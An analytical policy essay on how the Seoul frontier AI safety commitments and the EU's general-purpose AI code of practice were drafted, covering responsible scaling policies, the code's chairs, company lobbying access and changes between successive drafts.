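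The two texts also define frontier models in almost the same words. In the British guide, these models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the Seoul text has the same phrase with "the" instead of "today's". The wording is so close that whoever drafted the Seoul text very probably worked from the British guide or something copied from it. The resemblance between the two threshold schemes is weaker evidence, since it could have several explanations.

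### Who carried the idea

Christiano had the most visible role in spreading the proposal. He shaped the original version, Anthropic consulted him, and he sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while officials were preparing the British guide. Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped ARC Evals with the framing and language.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, laid some of the groundwork for the Seoul commitments. Markus Anderljung of GovAI wrote it with a large group of academics, nonprofit staff and employees of frontier developers, including Jade Leung, then at OpenAI. The paper gave the field a way to discuss the most capable models as a distinct regulatory problem, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* still used it in 2025.

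But the proposal's documented effect on this clause is small. The British government cited it only in a footnote about training data, not in the section on scaling. According to the Oxford group, the proposal defines frontier AI by whether a model could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, while the Seoul definition uses only a model's general capability. Company and nonprofit researchers had worked together before the proposal appeared, which may well have made it easier to accept, but the wording of the Seoul definition comes from British officials.

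Nobody has been named as the drafter of the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the two host governments said they had "secured" the commitments from the companies. In the same press release, the Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, said the companies had "established" them in collaboration with the governments. These accounts differ on who wrote the text, but both could be true if officials proposed it and the companies negotiated it.

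The press release includes praise from Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, and from executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Barnes called international agreement on "red lines" vital and credited Britain and South Korea with leadership in establishing the commitments. Her endorsement shows that METR approved of the result, but it isn't evidence that METR helped write it.

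### A test for companies, or a format they already used

The case that the nonprofits acted as a counterweight begins with the fact that an evaluation nonprofit devised the idea. The July 2023 promises that the British guide drew on did not include capability thresholds. After Seoul, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set out the matching elements and found that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed public commitments containing them. If that is right, the other thirteen signatories had agreed to something they had not yet done.

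Outsiders could also use the texts to criticise the companies. *Responsible Scaling*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's policy against the British guide. GovAI designed a rubric for grading company frameworks. A published threshold gives such critics a more definite standard for judging a company's conduct than a general promise to be responsible.

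However, the three developers that already had such policies were among the most important signatories. For them, the Seoul text mostly confirmed existing practice. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed it as a way to spread practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before. Anthropic had openly wanted its competitors to accept the same constraints. That is compatible with a sincere concern for safety, but a firm would also want this if it were already bearing the burden of a rule that its rivals had not adopted.

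The format drew two kinds of criticism. Stilgoe (2023), in *Figuring on Biggering*, argued in the week of the Bletchley summit that the new proposals for responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. Some people in the AI safety community worried that the policies would replace a real halt. One forum post listed by elifland (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies*, called them "Risk Management Done Wrong" in its title. evhub disagreed in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas tests that determined whether a company could continue were a concrete first step.

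ARC Evals responded to this worry on 26 October, the day before the British guide came out, by adding an explicit statement to its page that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. That counts against the idea that the nonprofit was trying to spare companies from legislation. But governments could adopt the format without the caveat, and the Seoul text, which was voluntary, did not promise later rules.

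The most serious weakness in the Seoul text, the companies' control over their own thresholds, came from the evaluators' original design, in which each developer wrote its own responsible scaling policy. ARC Evals accepted this in exchange for speed, and hoped that public criticism and later regulation would raise the standard. Company lobbyists may have widened this discretion at Seoul, but it could have reached the text without them. The evidence therefore supports the counterweight view on where the test came from, and gives the second-channel view a good argument about who was allowed to apply it.

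### What became of the threshold pledges

Governments also tried to share control at Seoul, where twenty-seven countries agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was working on the same problem and published guidance in June 2025 in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. More organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025.

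METR continued to compare the companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, but it reported only "intentions to explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties. Companies seem to have been slowest to adopt the accountability part of ARC Evals' original list.

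*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) was broader and harsher. It scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that their commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The low scores reflect a demanding scale as well as weak policies. But the British guide's test of agreement between observers was meant to prevent this vagueness about whether a company has kept a promise.

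Anthropic's pledge lasted through several revisions, and in May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic moved to version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

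Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is arguable. The promise to stop has no exception for competition, but the text allows signatories to change their "approaches" to any numbered commitment if they explain the changes publicly. A company could use that clause to defend almost any revision, although a critic could reply that changing an approach is different from abandoning the promise it served.

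The competitive exception has a precedent in the evaluators' own proposal. In 2023, ARC Evals foresaw that a cautious developer might fall behind reckless ones, and was willing to let it continue if it first exhausted the alternatives, kept working with governments on limits that would bind everyone, and admitted that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. The Seoul text contains none of those conditions. A signatory that continues for competitive reasons must publicly explain its new approach, but it need not admit that it has become unsafe.

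## Independent chairs and the drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Commission appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the EU code, and it published their biographies. Nobody has publicly named the people who drafted the Seoul commitments.

### Article 56 and the July 2024 call

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the provider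 can contest this.

Because those duties are brief, Article 56 requires the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate a code of practice that sets out the detail. The AI Office may invite all model providers to take part, and civil society, academics and other independent experts may support the process. The AI Office chose to let outsiders write the draft, which Article 56 did not require, and announced this on 30 July 2024 in its *Call for Expression of Interest*.

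The conditions for taking part depended on the type of applicant. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholder organisations had to be present in the EU, have a legitimate interest in the code and represent a wider group. Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" had to show their expertise, for example through publications or research posts, but did not need a European presence. An American evaluation nonprofit could qualify as an expert organisation, which was also the only route open to an American rights group without a European office.

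Chairs had to be academics or other independent experts with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the code, and the AI Office said it might publish the declarations of those it appointed. It did not pay the chairs, but it expected them to work weekly, with some intensive periods, between September 2024 and April 2025. These terms favoured people whose university, nonprofit or funder already paid them to work on AI policy.

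### The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs

The AI Office introduced its choices on 30 September 2024, when nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting. It had divided the work among four groups. IEU Monitoring (2024), a news site, republished the official biographies, which list these posts and earlier roles:

| Working group | Name and role | Post in September 2024 | Other roles in the biography |
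|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair for transparency | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency; adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair for copyright | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt | Former chair of the European Copyright Society |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair for transparency | Society lead at a Stanford centre that studies AI models | None |
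| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair for copyright | Law professor, University of Ottawa | None |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | None |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Founder of the nonprofit AI for People |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer | DeepMind; helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's research team |
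| 3. Risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila | Turing Award winner |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Director, KIRA Center, a Berlin AI policy nonprofit | Lead writer of the International AI Safety Report |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral student, University of Cambridge | Adviser to the UK technology secretary; co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute; Mila; San Francisco start-ups |
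| 4. Internal governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow, Stanford University | Member of the European Parliament, 2009–2019; UN advisory body on AI |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Deputy director of GovAI; UK Cabinet Office; the consultancy EY |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral student, Stanford University | Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |

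Only Zacherl's biography lists a frontier developer as a former employer. He worked at DeepMind on simulations for training groups of AI agents, which was not closely related to the company's policy work. Oliver's biography mentions industry experience but does not name the firms. Judged by past employment alone, the chairs had fewer company ties than the network from which Britain recruited its Taskforce.

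The chairs' other connections to AI developers were closer. Anderljung had written *Frontier AI Regulation* with a group that included employees of frontier developers. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped build a government institute that depended on companies for access to unreleased models. These connections breach a rule against interests that could affect impartiality only if the rule is read to cover shared outlook, which a declaration form could not easily capture.

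The people leading the work on risk also had many earlier ties to one another. Both of Bengio's vice-chairs had already worked in an organisation or project he led. Rajkumar had been a researcher at his institute, Mila, and Privitera was lead writer of the report he chaired. Three of the nine leaders of the groups on risk and governance had worked for the British government or its AI Safety Institute. These ties may only reflect how few people had relevant experience in 2024, but they are also what Haas would expect of an epistemic community.

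None of the thirteen biographies lists a job at an established rights organisation or a body representing authors. Ziosi came closest, through AI for People and her doctoral research on algorithmic bias. Castets-Renard had studied the effects of technology on human rights, but her work on the code dealt with copyright. The AI Office said it had selected for expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

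### From one draft to the next

The AI Office gave the chairs a proposal for the list of systemic risks. The chairs were to base the first draft on almost 430 submissions to a public consultation. The AI Office also wanted the code to take account of international texts such as the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers.

In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission announced that model providers would meet the chairs on 23 October, about two weeks before the chairs expected to share their first draft. The chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some possibly drawn from the companies' own consultation submissions. The Commission said it was holding separate sessions for providers because they were the code's main addressees.

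The dates in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on the drafting process, make it possible to follow one complete round:

- On 19 December 2024 the AI Office published the chairs' second draft and opened an online survey for comments.
- In the week of 13 January 2025 the four working groups met online to discuss it.
- In the week of 20 January the chairs held workshops with model providers and met a subgroup of the AI Board.
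- On 27 January all participants could attend a summary meeting.
- On 11 March the AI Office published the third draft.

Participants could comment during the working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then had to turn the comments into a new text, and one of them coordinated the four groups' drafts with the AI Office. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and wanted the result to reflect their submissions "as far as possible". It did not provide for a vote, so a few people had to judge what to do with each comment.

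In both January and March, the providers' workshops took place a week after the working groups, so companies could respond privately to points that everyone else had made in front of them. Other participants had no comparable session to answer the companies. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. The AI Office had promised to give all participants high-level minutes.

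### Decisions the chairs did not control

The Commission kept several decisions for itself. It issued separate guidelines on key concepts, and the AI Office wrote the template for the summary of training content, one of the matters authors and publishers cared about most. The chairs could use the code to add detail to that summary but could not set its basic form.

If the AI Office and the AI Board judged the code adequate, the Commission could give it general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a legal measure for carrying out EU legislation. If the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules instead. In the week before the EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate, as Partnership on AI, one of the participating organisations, noted.

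Companies could refuse to sign the code. Meta and Google had cast doubt on their participation months before the text was final, and the AI Office planned a closing meeting at which providers could say whether they expected to use the code. The chairs therefore needed a text strict enough for officials to accept but not so strict that companies would refuse to sign.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a civil society representative who said the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would concede enough to get them. This is one participant's view, and the companies' leverage was limited because a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance by other means. But the risk that no company would sign could push even a wholly independent chair towards the companies' position.

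The chairs had no formal role after the code was drafted. The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code coherently. This gives the companies a continuing role in deciding how the code works in practice.

### Who had access to the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, published its investigation with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. The two groups relied on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on company lobbying papers. They reported these figures:

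- More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part.
- The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.
- Fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, were on the reported list for the provider workshops.
- Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft.

If the list is right, fewer than one in ten approved organisations could attend the provider workshops. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral AI.

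The other 350 or so organisations could take only a limited part in the working-group meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants could vote for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or type comments and could react to speakers only with emojis, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive it, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

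Sources also told the investigators that the AI Office had not distributed the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If so, people outside those meetings could not know which company arguments the chairs had heard or respond to them. When civil society finally got its workshop, van der Geest said, the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. Some organisations had left the process by then, and others stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

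Google had made nearly the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, the company said that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were indeed a small minority, at about thirty of nearly 400 organisations. Participants voted on which questions to raise at a meeting, so a large group of publishers or rights advocates could push a company's question down the list. Numbers mattered much less when the chairs wrote the draft, because nobody voted on it. A company that had questioned the chairs for an hour in a small workshop had a better opportunity to influence them than dozens of organisations competing for ten questions.

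The Commission rejected the allegation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been equally able to contribute "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission's own announcements contradict the claim about channels, since they describe provider-only workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission could instead have argued that a code is useless if the firms that must follow it cannot explain what is feasible, and that technical discussion is difficult among a thousand people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain made a similar defence, saying the design could be seen as a compromise because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

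Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns on corporate lobbying, and its report is an argument as well as an investigation. Its account of the meetings depends on the people who agreed to speak to it, but the official announcements support its central point about separate access. Its evidence that unequal access changed the text depends instead on comparing the drafts with the lobbying papers.

The consultancies that the Commission hired to support the drafting were also accused of conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups were taking the allegation to the European Ombudsman.

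Evaluation nonprofits and AI governance institutes could not attend the provider workshops either, unless one of their people was a chair. The companies met regularly and in private with the drafters, so they did not need sympathetic experts to relay their views. The second-channel view of lab-adjacent experts is therefore less necessary to explain concessions to industry. The workshops also made the chairs' own judgement more important, because only they and the officials were there to challenge what a company said.

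### The code on AI-generated content

In September 2025 the AI Office began work on another code under the same Act. It covers Article 50, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form machines can detect. The article also requires people and organisations using these systems to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The AI Office kept the same basic method, in which outside experts lead working groups and write successive drafts.

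The AI Office also kept most of the rules for choosing chairs. According to Werner (2025), *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*, chairs had to be academics or independent experts, were unpaid, and had to accept that the AI Office might publish their declarations of interests. The AI Office also barred chairs from being participants, a rule it had not spelled out in the July 2024 call.

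Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking and detection, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, and Anja Bechmann chaired the group on labelling, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. None of the thirteen earlier chairs and vice-chairs returned, probably because detecting synthetic images and labelling news content require different expertise from assessing catastrophic risk.

Access changed more than the selection of chairs did. The European Commission says it invited all participants and observers to the plenaries, working-group meetings and thematic workshops. At the sessions on 17 and 18 November 2025, providers of generative AI attended the same workshops as civil society, researchers and makers of detection tools. The Commission put the minutes and a list of participants online (European Commission, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*, 2025). People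 involved in the earlier code had complained that they received neither.

Private contact may have continued. The University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* mentions bilateral discussions among the dozens of meetings held over eight months. It does not identify the participants, who may have included rights groups and national governments as well as companies. A company could also send more staff to an open workshop and write longer comments than a small nonprofit could.

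Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, wrote that the chairs had to balance conflicting views while remaining true to the law. They had begun only in November, working from 187 written submissions and the discussions at three workshops, and conceded that they had not had time to write detailed proposals on every issue. They also left the scope of key definitions and exceptions to guidelines that the Commission was preparing in parallel, so the Commission kept control of those limits on this code too.

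The chairs' December draft asked providers to combine several methods of marking. Where the format allowed it, a provider would attach digitally signed information about a file's origin and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content. Where those methods fell short, it would keep fingerprints or logs that could later identify its output. In the second draft, published in March, the chairs made fingerprinting and logging optional and removed a scheme for distinguishing AI-generated from AI-assisted content (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*, 2026). The Commission presented the new draft as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome for signatories.

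The chairs relaxed the text of the transparency code even though companies had no separate workshops. This weakens the argument that provider workshops alone explain the concessions in the earlier general-purpose AI code. Industry could also object in the open meetings. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* reported that at the third round, held after the March draft, industry complained of compliance burdens and overly prescriptive rules, while civil society and researchers asked for stronger safeguards. The Commission was also trying to simplify its digital rules, and member states and members of the European Parliament had contributed to the March draft. Some changes may have corrected measures that would not have worked.

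The two codes do not make a controlled comparison, because watermarks raise different commercial questions from outside testing of a frontier model, and the labelling code applies to publishers and other users of AI as well as to AI developers. The Commission published the final text of the labelling code on 10 June 2026, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July.

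## Tracing influence through successive drafts

Companies had better access to the chairs of the EU code than other participants did, but that matters only if it changed the text. The chairs released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Companies, rights groups and trade associations put some of their demands in writing, so readers can partly check for influence by comparing those demands with the changes from one version to the next.

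### How to trace a change

1. Collect every public version of the text, with its date.
2. Align the clauses by subject.
3. Classify each change as stronger, weaker or moved.
4. Match each change to submissions that someone sent before it.
5. Test other explanations, such as legal advice, government pressure or the drafters' own judgement.

The number of clauses is a poor guide to alignment. The chairs cut the commitments from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but they also reorganised the text, so the lower number doesn't show that the code became weaker. They removed the key performance indicators, which would have measured whether signatories were keeping their commitments, and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Reasonable people could classify that change either way. Moved clauses need their own category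 because a clause can keep its wording but lose its force when drafters put it in an optional list.

At the matching stage, a shared phrase is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, since many parties may hold the same opinion. Including failed requests is also important, because looking only at successful ones would make every lobbyist seem powerful.

The chairs' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, help trace influence by explaining why some commitments changed. The chairs also warned that they might not yet have got to the clauses that stayed the same, so an unchanged clause does not show that they had rejected someone's objection.

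Comparing drafts cannot recover what people said in private meetings. The chairs counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, but outsiders can read only those that someone has released or leaked. The method also misses ideas that nobody drafted. If a company persuaded everyone in advance that a rule was unrealistic, the drafts would not show its influence.

### Illegal discrimination

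In the first draft, the chairs listed six systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, thought the word "illegal" made this risk too narrow. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2024) argued that nobody was sure how anti-discrimination law applied to AI models, and that European equality bodies had long recognised the limits of the law's list of protected characteristics. The chairs kept the word in December.

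They also kept discrimination among the five "selected" risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. Their examples included models used in high-stakes automated decisions and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy, surveillance and child sexual abuse material. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief comparing all four versions, wrote that the second draft had made discrimination optional, but that draft still listed it as a selected risk. The change came in the third draft, so any submission that caused it must have reached the chairs or the Commission before 11 March 2025.

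Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft urged EU member states, in identical wording, to have the chairs move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list. It concluded that the companies had coordinated their positions, although both could also have copied the passage from a trade association. Germany's public lobbying register, in *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists three papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent to the economy ministry in December 2024 and February 2025. The dates are consistent with one of these being the paper Corporate Europe Observatory saw, but the register does not show whether it was.

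In the third draft, the chairs made discrimination one of the "other types of risk for potential consideration", which a provider had to assess only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. This is the strongest evidence of company influence in the code's drafting history, because the change matched an earlier request that the two companies had made in the same words.

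The AI Act's definition of systemic risk offers a serious rival explanation. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a model doesn't need unusual capabilities to discriminate. The chairs' December wording already reflected this difference, tying harmful manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy but discrimination to a model's "propensities". The AI Office also noted in the same draft that the list of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because the definition had to apply uniformly to all providers. Officials were therefore reconsidering the list on legal grounds before Microsoft sent its February papers.

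The chairs justified the move by saying that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to these risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act does not require assessments of risks to fundamental rights. Most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, so a company that only supplies the underlying model could escape them. CDT also cited research in which larger models were better at understanding African-American English but more prejudiced against it, which suggests that discrimination can grow with a model's capabilities.

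CDT's argument about the other laws is stronger than the chairs'. The chairs' reading of the definition is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out lobbying, because companies often lobby successfully by giving officials a legal reason to do what the companies want.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, protested against the third draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said they had never intended. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called this reinterpretation of the law undemocratic and urged Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose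 AI Code of Practice* reported seven signatories, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members.

In April, civil society participants made a similar argument in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025). They said the Act required providers to assess every systemic risk, even when companies building products on the providers' models also had duties under the law.

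The protests recovered part of what rights groups had lost. The final code published by the European Commission requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and analyse whether they are systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the end of the optional list and asked the AI Office to add discrimination by name when it next reviews the code.

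In April 2025 Microsoft sent the German economy ministry its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, in which it asked for harmful manipulation to be moved, as discrimination had been. Microsoft argued that the risk depended on how others deployed a model and that the AI Act already banned manipulative techniques. These arguments resemble those for moving discrimination, but this time they failed, which suggests that companies could not simply remove the risks they disliked.

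The shorter list also matches the priorities of many AI safety researchers, who worry more about weapons and loss of control than about bias. This may be an example of the second channel, with experts dropping a risk that companies also wanted to drop. But the working group on risk assessment did have expertise on bias, since one of its vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, had studied the subject. The drafts cannot show whether its members moved the clause because of their own convictions, legal advice or pressure.

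### Copyright

Companies resisted the copyright measures more than any others. Someone from an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's opposition to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" its opposition on copyright. In a document for a Swedish ministry, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

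The chairs' first draft set out broad duties. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, mentions policies covering the data that goes into a model and how others use the model, as well as web crawlers that respect website owners' instructions and avoid pirated material.

In the second draft, signatories had to carry out "a copyright due diligence" when they acquired training data from another company. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with the third draft, in which they only had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. In the second draft, published in December, the chairs asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances from a supplier and to judge whether they were plausible, and they ruled out any duty to check datasets work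 by work. The main change in the third draft, published in March, was that it dropped the expectation that the buyer would examine the supplier's answers.

The investigators also wrote that a prohibition on infringing uses of a model had become "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. But the second draft had two relevant clauses. One required signatories to ban infringing uses in their terms and conditions, and the other required "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing works it had learned from. The new wording is much closer to the second clause. If it replaced that clause, the change was only from "best" to "reasonable" efforts, and comparing it with the first clause exaggerates the concession.

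Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would require them to prove compliance and so reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The third draft met much of that complaint. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented the section as the same core measures "in a simplified and clearer form". The Börsenverein, the German book trade's association, disagreed, arguing in its *Stellungnahme zu CoP Entwurf3* (2025) that the chairs had settled open legal questions against authors. Industry's reaction supports the Börsenverein's view of which way the draft had moved. In Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve trade associations called the whole draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step.

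Neither side got all it wanted in the final text. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from known pirate sites. However, Torchio and Goodgeri found that the measures apply essentially to web crawling, which leaves out other sources such as user-generated content on a company's own platform. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, called the code simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts in *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* (2025). It was pleased with the treatment of other companies' datasets but complained of extra paperwork when rightsholders object. According to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the software industry alliance BSA welcomed the reference to the EU's exception for text and data mining.

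The companies won these concessions from two law professors with no listed ties to AI developers. Direct lobbying and a real legal dispute about text and data mining are enough to explain the changes, without assuming that sympathetic safety experts helped.

### Who gained from each change

The table covers eleven clauses whose history is reasonably clear. In two of them, the chairs kept a requirement that a company had asked them to drop.

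| Clause | Earlier version | Later version | Party favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | December: mandatory risk | March: optional risk | Model providers |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | March: optional list | July: duty to analyse whether they are systemic | Rights groups and MEPs |
| Harmful manipulation | March: mandatory risk | July: still mandatory | Rights groups and safety researchers |
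| Withholding a dangerous model | December: less specific | March: a process for deciding not to release it | Safety researchers |
| External assessment | March: required | July: still required, with an exemption | Evaluation organisations |
| Publishing safety documents | December: encouraged, with redactions | March: only where needed to manage systemic risks | Model providers |
| Datasets from other companies | December: "due diligence" | March: "reasonable efforts" to get information | Model providers |
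| Infringing output | December: "best efforts" | March: "reasonable efforts" | Model providers |
| Rightsholders' complaints | March: lighter duties, according to industry | July: more documentation | Authors and publishers |
| Early adequacy assessments | March: required | July: absent | Model providers |
| Whistleblower protection | March: included | July: absent | Model providers |

Providers gained in six rows and other parties in five, but the clauses vary so much in importance that the order of the changes is more informative than the totals. From December to March, the changes in the table mostly favoured companies, although the chairs also strengthened the rules on external assessment and on withholding models. Between March and July, rights groups won back some of what they had lost on risks, and authors did the same on complaints, while companies shed some of their duties to regulators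 and staff.

In its April paper, during the last round of drafting, Microsoft opposed the adequacy assessments, in which a provider would have described a model's expected risks to the AI Office four weeks after notifying it of the model. Microsoft said these assessments would often come before training had finished and would give a misleading picture. The final code does not include them. Torchio and Goodgeri regretted that regulators now need not receive a full report until a model's release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

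Microsoft was less successful with its other requests. It wanted external assessment to be optional, but the requirement stayed. It also wanted the systems around a model to be only an optional indicator of risk. But in the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that their assessments should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture and the software into which others might integrate the model. Of the four requests whose outcome is clear, including the one on manipulation, Microsoft got one.

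### The closed last round

The most important changes happened in the period that is hardest to trace. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March 2025, and the Commission expected a final code in May, but the text came out in July. No version from the months in between is public, so nobody outside the process can tell whether a clause disappeared in April or in the last week before publication.

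Torchio and Goodgeri reported that experts in the working groups had noticed a distinct lack of transparency by the Commission starting around the third draft. They thanked staff at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, which both followed the negotiations closely and wanted a strong code, so some of this account may come from people with a stake in the result.

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claiming that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz, who is independent of the labs, had been a Commission director responsible for fundamental rights. Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Their public criticism of the process fits the idea of a counterweight better than that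 of a second channel.

In July, five MEPs who had worked on the Act made a similar complaint. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they asked Virkkunen how due process had been respected if Parliament had no say on significant late changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text". They also alleged last-minute removals from the sections on public transparency, and weaker rules on risk assessment. As the word "reportedly" suggests, the MEPs may have relied on the same sources as Nemitz and Oueslati, so their complaint can't be counted as independent confirmation.

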